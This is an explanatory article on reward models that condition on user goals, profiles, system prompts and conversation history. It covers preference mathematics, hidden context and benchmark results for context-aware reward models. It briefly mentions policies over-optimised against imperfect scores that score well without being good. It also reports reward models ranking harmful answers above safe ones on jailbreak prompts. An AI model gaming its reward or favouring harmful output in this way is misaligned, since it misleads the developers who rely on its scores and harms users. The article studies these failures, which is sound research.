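# Reward models that take user goals, conversation history and system prompts as inputs

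## What reward models score and how context enters

A reward model is a program, usually a modified large language model, that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants and to choose among several answers an assistant has already written. The scores stand in for human judgment, which is too slow and costly to collect for every response a training run produces. In the simplest case, the score depends only on the user's request and the response. A context-conditioned reward model also uses information such as what the user wants to achieve, who the user is, what the business running the assistant has instructed, or what came earlier in the conversation. It may rank the same two responses differently when that information changes.

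### From comparisons to scores

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts, generate two responses to each, and ask a person or another AI model which response is better. Each record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The reward model scores both responses, and training adjusts its parameters until preferred responses tend to score higher. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula, converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer one response to the other.

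A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to every response's score would not change the predictions. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) make the same observation in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, where they measure a reward model's accuracy by differences between scores rather than by the scores themselves. A user profile can therefore affect the ranking only if it changes one response's score relative to another's.

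Developers use a trained reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a policy optimised hard against an imperfect score tends to produce responses that score well without being good. In best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, the policy generates N responses to one prompt (say, sixteen), the reward model scores them all, and the user receives only the top one.

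Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ in which models need the context. In Best-of-N, the reward model needs it at inference time, but the policy can do without it as long as one of the N responses happens to fit. In reinforcement learning, the policy needs it too. If the reward depends on whether the user is a beginner but the policy's input doesn't indicate this, the policy can learn only the answer that gets the highest average reward across beginners and experts, and the extra information in the reward adds noise to its training.

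### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

*RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) both sort scorers into three types: scalar reward models, generative reward models and prompted LLM judges.

A scalar reward model gives each response a single number as its score. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with generative reward models, describes how developers usually build one: they feed the prompt and response to a pre-trained language model as one text, then pass the model's last internal representation through a linear layer that outputs the score. Such models take little compute to run and often do well on material that resembles their training data, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, but they don't explain why one response beats another. Developers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the model disregarded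 a system prompt.

A generative reward model writes a judgment in ordinary text before it gives a preference or a score. This uses its ability to generate language, which a scalar model leaves largely unused. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term a little more broadly, to include models whose score comes from the probabilities they assign to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can inspect a written judgment, but the reason it states may not have produced the verdict.

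An LLM judge is an off-the-shelf language model that is prompted to score or compare responses but has not been trained to do so. *RightDiff* says these judges have broad world knowledge but, without a structured evaluation procedure, are prone to stylistic shortcuts, such as favouring the more polished answer.

The three categories overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), another survey, treats the prompted judge as the most common generative reward model and adds a hybrid that writes a critique, then outputs a number through a scalar layer. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers began with prompted judges, then fine-tuned models on example judgments and preferences, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning that rewards models for verdicts that can be checked. The categories still matter a good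 deal for evidence about context, because a finding about a prompted judge, which routinely follows written instructions, may not hold for a scalar model that was trained on few such instructions.

Context enters all three kinds of reward model as text. In their experiments, Pitis and colleagues added it through prompt templates, without changing any model's architecture. For a scalar model with seven billion parameters, they placed the context before the conversation, inside an instruction to write the reply that a reasonable human evaluator would score highest given that context. The candidate response came after the conversation, and the model scored the whole text. For prompted judges, they wrote the context into the grading instructions as the criterion to apply, and told the judge to ignore other aspects of the answer, including overall quality. For Prometheus 2, a language model trained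 to evaluate other models' answers, they put the context in the slot reserved for a scoring rubric.

### Four kinds of context

Ordinary reward models already receive the prompt. The response "Paris" scores well after a question about the capital of France and badly after one about the capital of Spain. The design of a scalar model doesn't separate the prompt from the context, so a user could give an ordinary reward model everything relevant by typing it into the request. In practice, people leave most of it out. The important questions are therefore which other information goes into the input and whether changing that information changes the ranking of the responses.

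Four kinds of information recur in the research.

- A stated goal describes what the user is trying to get done. Someone asks for a pasta recipe and mentions that dinner has to be on the table in fifteen minutes.
- A user profile is a description or record of the person, which someone wrote by hand or a system inferred from past behaviour. A language-learning app, for instance, has a record that the user reads German at beginner's level.
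- A system prompt holds standing instructions that come before the conversation, usually from the operator, the business or developer that deploys the assistant. An airline might instruct its assistant to keep replies under a hundred words and to discuss only bookings.
- Conversation history covers the earlier turns. A user who now wants an idea for dessert said ten minutes ago that her son is allergic to nuts.

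User goals, user profiles, system prompts and conversation history differ in who supplies them and how long they last. A goal may apply to only one request, while a profile may apply for years. The operator writes the system prompt, which the user may never see, and the user can contradict their own profile in the next message. History is the longest and least orderly of the four, since the one relevant line may be buried among many irrelevant ones. Pitis and colleagues tested criteria, scenarios, profiles and system prompts, but only in single-turn conversations, so their experiments offer no evidence about history.

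Pitis and colleagues illustrate how an instruction can change a ranking with two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One answer opens with light from the sun, and the other asks the reader to imagine a flashlight. The first ranks higher when the instruction is to be scientific, and the second ranks higher when the instruction is to explain it as if to a five-year-old. Without either instruction, neither answer is clearly better.

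### Why a comparison without context is ambiguous

People who compare responses for training data often disagree. Citing two earlier evaluation projects, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, Pitis and colleagues report that human annotators choosing between two responses agree as little as about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also quote an early paper on training language models from human preferences, in which Ziegler and colleagues called such evaluation subjective and multidimensional and said that they too found it hard to label consistently.

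An agreement rate of 65% could arise in different ways. If 77% of annotators would favour one response on every comparison and 23% the other, two annotators picked at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). They would also agree 65% of the time if everyone agreed on 30% of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest. In the first case, a steady minority may have a different reader in mind, and knowing the reader would help to predict their choices. In the second, most pairs are near ties or the annotators are careless, and added context would not help. Because both cases produce the same agreement rate, the rate alone is weaker support for conditioning on context than it first appears.

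When Pitis and colleagues stated a criterion or scenario alongside response pairs designed so that the preference reverses with the context, people chose the intended response at least 95% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 65%, because it measures agreement with a label rather than between annotators, the samples were small, and GPT-4 Turbo had written the pairs in a way that made the right choice easy once the context was known. The result does show that missing context can make an otherwise easy comparison undecidable.

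Pitis and colleagues describe annotators' judgments using a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded edition 2017). A value judgment is basic if the person making it means it to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. "This answer is better" is nearly always non-basic, because some fact about the reader or the purpose could reverse it. Pitis and colleagues think many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators are asked to make are non-basic. Their examples are a technical question, where the user's education matters, and a question of etiquette, where the user's location does.

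Under a strict reading of the definition, few judgments about responses are basic. Even the preference for a competent answer over an incompetent one reverses when the user is a teacher collecting examples of bad writing. In practice, it is more useful to ask which circumstances are likely enough, and change the judgment enough, that the data should record them.

When the data do not record who a response is for or why they want it, each annotator assumes a reader and a purpose, mostly without noticing. The dataset records the annotator's verdict but not these assumptions, which researchers call hidden context. A model trained on such data learns the assumptions along with the verdicts. Pitis and colleagues object that the usual method relies on annotators to imagine the right mixture of users, and on the training process to combine their disagreements sensibly. A developer cannot readily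 check whether either happens.

### One medical answer, two readers

In their medical example, the best answer to a question depends on whether the user is a doctor. Suppose somebody asks, "Can ibuprofen be taken with warfarin?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding.

Response A explains that ibuprofen impairs platelet function and irritates the stomach lining, that the usual clotting test does not detect all of the added risk, and that a prescriber who sees no alternative should keep the course short and consider a drug to protect the stomach. Response B advises against combining the two without first asking a doctor or pharmacist, says that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller, and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent help. Response C falsely states that the combination is harmless. The scores below are invented to show the mechanism.

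| Response | No context | User is a patient | User is a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical account | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| B: plain advice | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| C: false reassurance | −2.0 | −2.3 | −2.1 |

The column without context shows what a reward model might learn if most annotators had pictured a patient. B wins by a modest margin, which is enough that under Best-of-N a doctor who asks this question would receive B every time it was among the candidates. The minority of annotators who would have preferred A would not affect the outcome. With the context in the input, A ranks higher for the doctor and B ranks higher for the patient. This is a preference reversal, so no single ranking of A and B can serve both readers.

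C ranks last for both users because doctors and patients want different things from an answer, but neither wants a false one. A reward model that scored C higher because the user claimed a medical degree would be using the context wrongly. Even an accurate profile can mislead. If a doctor said two turns earlier that she was drafting a leaflet for her patients, she wants something close to B, and the conversation history should outweigh her profile. The assistant also usually can't verify that she is a doctor.

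### Four views of how context should enter

Pitis and colleagues favour stating the context in words, so that people can inspect the assumption behind a judgment and the model can score each response against it. Without such a description, a system can infer what the user wants from the user's earlier choices. Developers can also turn the context into a rubric for the specific request and score the response on that. A more cautious approach lets depth and tone vary with the reader but keeps the standards for accuracy and safety fixed.

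## The mathematics of preferences that depend on context

If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The difference r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the gap in favour of A. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. If B leads by 1, the gap is −1 and A's chance falls to 27%.

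For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). It is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this as the usual loss for reward models, as does *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). With enough data on one pair, the fitted reward gap settles at the log odds of the observed choices. If 73% of annotators choose A, for example, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

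### Why context must interact with the response

A context-conditioned reward model uses the same formula with the context z added to the input:

P(A preferred to B | x, z) = σ(r(x, z, A) − r(x, z, B))

Suppose the score of a response y is the sum of two terms, f(x, z) + s(x, z, y), where f doesn't depend on the response. The gap is then

[f(x, z) + s(x, z, A)] − [f(x, z) + s(x, z, B)] = s(x, z, A) − s(x, z, B)

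and f has cancelled. Two extra points for every response when the user is an expert therefore change nothing. Two extra points for technical detail alone go to the more technical response, so the gap changes. Only this kind of interaction between context and response affects a predicted preference.

Economists and statisticians face the same constraint when they model how people choose among products or modes of travel. According to the documentation for the statistics package Stata, a variable that describes only the chooser needs a separate coefficient for every alternative except one, because only differences in utility matter. A traveller's income, for instance, can make the train more or less attractive relative to the bus, but it can't make every mode of travel more likely at once.

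*Direct Preference Optimization* shows that adding a term f(x), which depends only on the prompt x, to the reward r(x, y) does not change the ideal policy. When training penalises drift from a starting model, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r(x, y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding f(x) to every score multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The same is true of a term f(x, z) that also depends on the context z, because the context can be treated as part of the prompt. In practice, large offsets can still make the training signal noisy and learning unstable, so earlier developers shifted scores to average zero for each prompt. The natural equivalent for a context-conditioned model is to do this for each combination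 of prompt and context.

Scores from different contexts are therefore not comparable without a further assumption. In the invented medical example, the technical answer scores 1.8 for a doctor and the plain answer scores 1.9 for a patient, but this doesn't mean that the patient is better served or that either answer is good. If a developer wants the assistant to pass a question to a human whenever the score falls below a single cutoff for all users, they need some other way to set the baseline for each context. One option is to assume that a particular response, such as a polite refusal, is worth the same in every context. Comparisons made within each context can't test that assumption.

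### What a pooled model learns

When the data omit the context, the reward model must give a response the same score for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the score that the standard fit produces. It defines hidden context broadly, including the annotator's identity, facts the annotator could see but the model can't, the criterion the annotator was applying, and momentary lapses of judgment.

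The standard way of fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons provably ranks responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other responses, taken over all hidden contexts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. When the loss is minimised, each response's predicted total of wins equals its observed total, apart from a small correction for regularisation (a penalty on large scores). A response that wins more often therefore needs a higher score. How strongly people prefer a response affects its score only if it makes them choose that response more often.

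Suppose 30% of users are novices, for whom answer A is better by 4 points, and 70% are experts, for whom it is worse by 1.

| Group | Share of users | Gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30% | +4 | 98.2% |
| Experts | 70% | −1 | 26.9% |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | +0.5 | 48.3% |

The average gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5 in favour of A. The average chance of choosing A is 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269, or about 48%, so A loses slightly more comparisons than it wins. With only two responses, Borda count ranks them by share of wins. The pooled model learns a gap of ln(0.483/0.517), or about −0.07, so it scores B higher.

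Stronger preferences among the novices wouldn't change this. If their gap were 40 instead of 4, the average gap would be +11.3, but novices can't choose A more than 100% of the time, so A would still win less than 49% of comparisons. A larger share of novices would change the result. With their gap at 4, A has the higher average utility once novices exceed 20% of users, but the pooled model scores A higher only once they exceed about 32%.

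Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

Average utility isn't always the better standard. It assumes that a point of utility means the same for a novice as for an expert. It also gives extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous. Their claim is only that developers should not treat scores learned from comparisons as average utilities.

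Borda count and average utility give the same ranking when hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's utility. Ordinary carelessness might fit this condition, but a preference reversal doesn't, because the user's expertise raises the utility of one response relative to the other. In the example, most of the utility gaps are slightly negative, but a minority are positive and large enough to make the average positive.

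With three or more responses, the pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority and the average agree on every pair. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has utility 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who values a, and 1 for the rest. Response c has utility 2 for everyone. Response a has the highest average utility and beats each of the others with 60% of the votes. But b has a higher Borda count than a, 0.60 against 0.57, because b beats c with 90% of the votes. If c were removed, a would come first. The top-ranked response can therefore depend on which other responses were in the training data.

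Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who value a most falsely claimed to prefer c to b, the Borda count of b would fall to 0.40 and a would come first.

### Detecting hidden context and recording it

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response. They built both these models and ordinary scalar ones for comparison from a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using Anthropic's public comparison data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness.

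At first the criterion wasn't really hidden, because most of the harmlessness pairs had prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the models could infer the criterion from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. The ordinary model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

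The outputs of the models that produce distributions did reflect the missing criterion. In one version, the prompt and response explained a 0.89 share of the variation in utility for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combination. Another version ranked the harmful response higher 32.1% of the time when it used average scores. Using a score near the bottom of each distribution instead cut this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. These results cover only the reward models' scores, since the researchers didn't train an assistant on them. The labels were also noisy. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion, its labels matched the original human labels only 63% of the time.

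Pitis and colleagues object that a distribution leaves the preference unresolved. It can show that people disagree about A, but not which answer suits the person asking.

Recording the context solves this problem. When each comparison in the example is marked "novice" or "expert", a conditional model can fit the two groups separately. Novices choose A 98.2% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of +4, and experts choose it 26.9% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −1, so the model recovers both gaps. Compared with giving everyone B, giving everyone A raises average utility by 0.5 points, and giving each group its preferred answer raises it by 1.2.

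This recovery takes a lot of data, particularly where preferences are strong. If novices made 300 of 1,000 comparisons, they would choose B in only about five. The estimate of their gap would have a standard error of roughly 0.43, compared with 0.09 for the experts. The model would correctly predict which answer novices prefer but would estimate the strength of that preference only roughly.

### Separating prediction errors from wrong guesses about context

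A deployed system often has to guess the context as well as score the responses. Pitis and colleagues derived an upper bound on the resulting error that separates these two tasks. They treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, and define the correct gap for a prompt as the average of the gaps in each possible context, weighted by how likely each context is. The ordinary pooled fit does not meet this average-utility standard.

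For a given prompt and pair of responses, let D(z) be the true gap in context z and E(z) the model's estimate of it. Let p(z) be the true probability of that context and q(z) the system's estimate of that probability. The total error is

|Σ p(z)D(z) − Σ q(z)E(z)|

Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)E(z) inside the bars gives

|Σ p(z)[D(z) − E(z)] + Σ E(z)[p(z) − q(z)]|

The absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values, so the error is at most

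Σ p(z)|D(z) − E(z)| + Σ |E(z)| |p(z) − q(z)|

The left-hand sum measures how badly the model predicts preferences when given the context. The right-hand sum measures how badly the system infers the context, with more weight on contexts where the model rates the responses very differently.

The bound is simpler when there is one true context c and the system guesses a single context g:

|D(c) − E(g)| ≤ |D(c) − E(c)| + |E(c) − E(g)|

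For example, an expert's true gap might be −1. The model's estimate for experts is −0.8, but the system wrongly guesses that she is a novice and uses the estimate for novices, +3.5. The prediction error is |−1 − (−0.8)| = 0.2, and the error from the wrong guess is |−0.8 − 3.5| = 4.3. They sum to 4.5, which here equals the actual error, |−1 − 3.5|. The system predicts a 97% chance that she will choose A, when the true probability is 27%. Correcting the estimate for experts to exactly −1 wouldn't help her, because the system is using the estimate for novices.

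The bound can also overstate the error. Suppose A leads by 2 points in every context and the model knows this. Guessing the context wrongly then does no harm, but the version for several contexts still adds a penalty for the wrong probabilities. Both versions also measure errors in the size of the gap, and many such errors don't change the ranking. If the model had estimated −3 for novices, it would have been wrong by 2 points about the expert and still given her the right answer.

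The bound is an algebraic fact, so it can't show that either error is small in practice. Pitis and colleagues use it to argue about how annotators should use their time. With no context, all the difficulty is in predicting preferences from the prompt. At the other extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is A", which makes prediction trivial but makes guessing the context as hard as writing the answer. They conjecture that the trade-off between these extremes is smooth, and that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible responses. If so, it may be better for annotators to describe the context than to rank more responses to ambiguous prompts. The argument depends on models predicting preferences well once they have the context, which Pitis and colleagues built their datasets and trained their model to test.

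### A different meaning of "context" in choice theory

Economists who study choice also write about context, but they often mean the options on offer. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposed a model called contextual utility for choices between lotteries. People who face the same pair of lotteries twice, even minutes apart, often switch. Many models explain this by making the probability of choosing a lottery depend on its lead in utility, as Bradley-Terry does. Contextual utility first divides that lead by the range of utilities at stake:

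P(S chosen over T) = H(λ × [V(S) − V(T)] / [V(best) − V(worst)])

V(S) and V(T) are the values of the two lotteries, and V(best) and V(worst) are the values of receiving the best and worst prizes in the pair for certain. H is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function, and λ measures how precisely the person chooses.

Wilcox had two reasons for dividing by the range. In hearing experiments, people confuse the same tones more often when the full set of tones covers a wider range, and a wider range of prizes might similarly make judgments of value less precise. The other reason was mathematical. Multiplying every value of a utility function by a positive constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. It changes the differences in utility but not the ratios between those differences. In models based on simple differences, a more risk-averse person can therefore be less likely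 to choose the safer lottery in some pairs. Dividing by the range prevents this, provided the people being compared choose with equal precision and judge probabilities the same way.

In one of his examples, a person who cares only about expected winnings chooses between pairs of three lotteries, C, D and E, worth 162, 160 and 150 on average. C is worth 12 more than E and D is worth 10 more, so Bradley-Terry would predict that the person chooses C over E more reliably than D over E. But the prizes in C and E together range over 400, while those in D and E range over 300. Dividing each difference by its range gives 12/400 = 0.030 for C and 10/300 = 0.033 for D, so the person chooses D over E more reliably than C over E.

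Wilcox tested the model on data from an experiment in which 80 people chose between lotteries with different sets of prizes. He fitted contextual utility and three rival models to choices from two sets of prizes, then used them to predict choices from another set. People took the safer lottery 76% of the time in the first two sets and 38% of the time in the other. Contextual utility predicted choices from the other set significantly better than every rival, but its advantage on the data used for fitting was less clear.

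In Wilcox's model, context can't reverse a preference, because dividing the difference in utility by a positive range makes a choice more or less reliable but never changes which lottery is more likely to be chosen. In a context-conditioned reward model, the context z is information about the user or the situation, and it can change the sign of the difference in reward. Wilcox's model is still relevant to reward models because it lets the amount of noise in people's choices vary between situations, while Bradley-Terry keeps it constant.

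### What pairwise data cannot identify

Pairwise data determine neither the overall level of the scores nor their scale. *Multiple Choice*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, shows that multiplying every utility by the same positive constant leaves all choices unchanged, so analysts set the size of the random error by convention. The Bradley-Terry model does this by using the logistic function with no adjustable scale. If novices and experts choose with different amounts of noise, the data reveal only the size of each group's score gaps relative to that group's noise.

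In the example above, the novices' fitted gap of +4 could reflect a true gap of 4 with ordinary noise, or a true gap of 1 among people who choose four times as precisely. In the second case, the average gap is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so B is the better single answer. The claim that pooling picks the wrong answer therefore assumes that both groups choose with the same amount of noise. The conditional model's ranking within each group doesn't depend on that assumption.

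Pooled comparisons also can't reveal the average utility of a mixed population. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two example populations. In the first, answer B is better than A by 3 for half the people and worse by 1 for the rest. In the second, B is better by 1 for half and worse by 3 for the rest. If everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, half of each population picks B, although B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. No method can use these choices to distinguish the two populations, however many it collects.

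Even if we know how noisy people's choices are, the share of people who choose A doesn't determine the average gap. A population in which everyone has a gap of −0.07 would choose A 48% of the time, just like the mixture of novices and experts whose average gap is +0.5. Repeated choices by the same person would distinguish the two cases. If people judged the same pair twice, with fresh noise each time, they would repeat their choice about 71% of the time in the mixed population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. Methods that infer a user's type from past choices depend on such patterns, which are lost when developers discard annotators' identities.

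Finally, a comparison records which option someone chose but not why. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chef who wants flavourful mushrooms and a collector who wants exotic-looking ones. If one mushroom is both tastier and more exotic-looking, they both choose it. They choose differently only when one mushroom is tastier and the other looks more exotic. Similarly, if the technical answers that doctors choose are also longer, a reward model could fit their choices equally well by rewarding technical detail or length. The paper proposes asking people which features decided their choice, then creating new comparisons in which the features they didn't mention are swapped between the options. This adds information about why people chose an option, but it assumes that the unmentioned features didn't matter.

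## Stating the context in words

If a comparison doesn't record why someone preferred an answer, the most direct fix is to add a sentence stating the reason, such as "the reader is a doctor" or "the user has fifteen minutes to cook".

People can read and check a written context. If an assistant keeps giving simplified answers to a pharmacist, a developer can open the pharmacist's profile and find that it wrongly describes her as a patient. The developer could not find this error by reading a profile stored as a list of learned numbers. One reward model can also serve every user, because only the text changes, and a new user can describe what she wants before rating any answers. Pitis and colleagues add that a developer with a separate score for each context does not have to use the Borda count, and can instead average the utilities, where these are comparable, or hold a vote among a chosen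 panel of user types.

Users can also correct a wrong description, and they seem to value being asked. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 530 people in 52 countries about ways of personalising an assistant. Respondents viewed methods that ask for their preferences more favourably than methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

These advantages are worth little unless the reward model changes its ranking correctly when the description changes. Earlier datasets were a poor test of this. In Preference Bench, a set of comparisons that each come with a written criterion, the better response was usually better under any criterion, so the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM chose the right response 88.8% of the time without seeing the criterion and 91.0% with it.

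### Data in which the preference reverses

Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data. Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and one response is preferred in the first context and the other in the second. A model that ignores the context ranks the responses the same way both times, so it is right for only one of the two contexts and scores 50%, however well it judges general quality.

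In one example, the prompt requests a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C, dietary fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s. The other covers sales, market reach and supply chains. The context comes in two versions:

| Version | Favours the nutrition and history response | Favours the economics response |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Uses verified nutritional facts and historical data | Considers the economic impact on the food industry |
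| Scenario | A student is writing about a food controversy for a nutrition class | A student is preparing for a business studies competition |

Both responses, as printed in the paper, are single paragraphs that announce an essay, so neither contains the five paragraphs the user requested. The test measures whether a model can match a response to a context, and a model can pass it without detecting that both responses fall short.

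Pitis and colleagues started from about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo chose two specific criteria from different categories, such as factual accuracy and humour, and wrote a response to suit each. Its instructions ruled out direct opposites such as "short" and "detailed". It then reviewed the results, with instructions to reject anything doubtful. For each criterion in the remaining pairs, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it, and it reviewed those scenarios too. If either half of a pair failed, the researchers dropped both. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common.

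The researchers did the human check themselves, on 100 randomly chosen comparisons from each version with the labels hidden. Their choices matched 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. People unfamiliar with the project might have agreed less often, particularly on scenarios, where the reader has to guess what the situation calls for.

### Accuracy with and without the context

Pitis and colleagues then trained a context-aware reward model called CARM. They fine-tuned Mistral RM, a scalar reward model with seven billion parameters, on about 34,000 comparisons. Each training pair supplied two comparisons, one with its criterion and one with its scenario, and another 13,333 came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The UltraFeedback comparisons carried vague contexts such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", presumably so that the model would keep its ordinary judgment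 when the context was uninformative. Training took about eight hours on one GPU.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model chose the labelled response, first without the context and then with it. Multifaceted Bench uses system prompts as context. The profiles column shows average accuracy across five user profiles when the input includes the profile.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Profiles |
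|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (scalar) | 52.3 → 87.6 | 52.3 → 77.3 | 50.2 → 65.5 | 74.6 |
| Mistral RM (scalar) | 51.0 → 86.7 | 51.0 → 74.9 | 51.6 → 67.9 | 70.7 |
| CARM (scalar, fine-tuned) | 51.1 → 98.5 | 51.1 → 96.2 | 51.7 → 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B (prompted judge) | 51.6 → 92.5 | 51.6 → 81.1 | 50.6 → 68.7 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | 50.2 → 90.1 | 50.0 → 74.8 | 50.1 → 64.0 | 73.8 |

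UltraRM had no special training in using criteria, yet a one-sentence criterion raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 87.6%. Ordinary reward models evidently get some ability to use written context from the language models they are built on. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining errors. Training a smaller, two-billion-parameter reward model on the same data also raised its accuracy with criteria from 76.1% to 96.8%.

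CARM's lead over GPT-4 Turbo calls for caution because CARM had trained on thousands of examples from the same generator as the test, while GPT-4 Turbo had to rate each response separately with a whole number from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test because CARM had not trained on it, and CARM beat the model it started from by 10.8 points there. Fine-tuning did little harm to CARM's judgment when no context was added. On 1,000 real conversations, it predicted the user's choice 77.2% of the time, compared with 77.6% for Mistral RM. But even CARM often kept to its usual ranking when the context required a bad or nonsensical answer.

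### Why broad contexts predict less

Accuracy falls as the context moves from criteria to scenarios, system prompts and profiles. Criteria and scenarios can be compared most directly, since the prompts and responses are identical. A criterion names the property that matters, while a model given a scenario must infer it, for example that a nutrition teacher will want facts about food. This extra step lowered accuracy by 15.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 10.3 for UltraRM, but only 2.3 for CARM, so training can teach most of this inference.

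The same profile has to be used for every question the user might ask, and for many questions it contains nothing useful. For example, one of the five profiles describes someone who wants precise, direct and practical information, but this doesn't determine whether an essay about pizza should discuss vitamins or sales.

The labels also get less reliable. Pitis and colleagues didn't write the responses in Multifaceted Bench so that the preference between them would reverse with the system prompt, which they suggest is one reason for the lower scores. For the profiles, GPT-4 Turbo produced the labels by playing the user and reasoning about the two responses side by side before choosing. When it later rated the responses one at a time without reasoning, it matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the labels and the scoring method rather than from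 a failure to understand the profile.

Broad contexts are still attractive because they are easier to supply. A user can write one profile and keep it for years, but won't write a criterion for every request. This is the trade-off in the error bound, where a more specific context makes preferences easier to predict but is harder to find.

### Writing the profile from a few choices

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the profile on the user's behalf. The five profiles were synthetic. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 20 candidates, each from 20 comparisons whose winners the researchers had assigned at random, and the researchers kept five whose preferences often conflicted. GPT-4 Turbo then made choices as if it were a user with each profile. It wrote a new description of the user from 2, 8 or 32 of those choices, without seeing the profile, and CARM used that description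 to predict choices on the test prompts.

| Accuracy of CARM (%) | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | Original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five profiles | 52.8 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| Profile 3 (likes stories and metaphor) | 31.3 | 55.5 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| Profile 5 (practical, inclusive, some humour) | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

On average, two choices gave 40% of the improvement that the original profile gave, and 32 choices gave 85%. Profile 3 gained most because CARM's default assumptions conflicted with it. Without a profile, CARM disagreed with this user more than two-thirds of the time, but it agreed with Profile 2, who prefers plain facts, 78.0% of the time. Profile 5, which mixes many loosely related wishes, got only about half of its possible gain from 32 choices.

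A real user would probably need more than 32 choices. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and interpreted them, and each choice was between two responses written to differ sharply. People choose less consistently, and the responses they compare are often similar.

Writing a description may matter in itself. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pasted a user's past comparisons directly into a reward model's input. Reversing all the labels to describe someone with the opposite tastes hardly changed the model's scores.

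### Tests on real requests and human judgments

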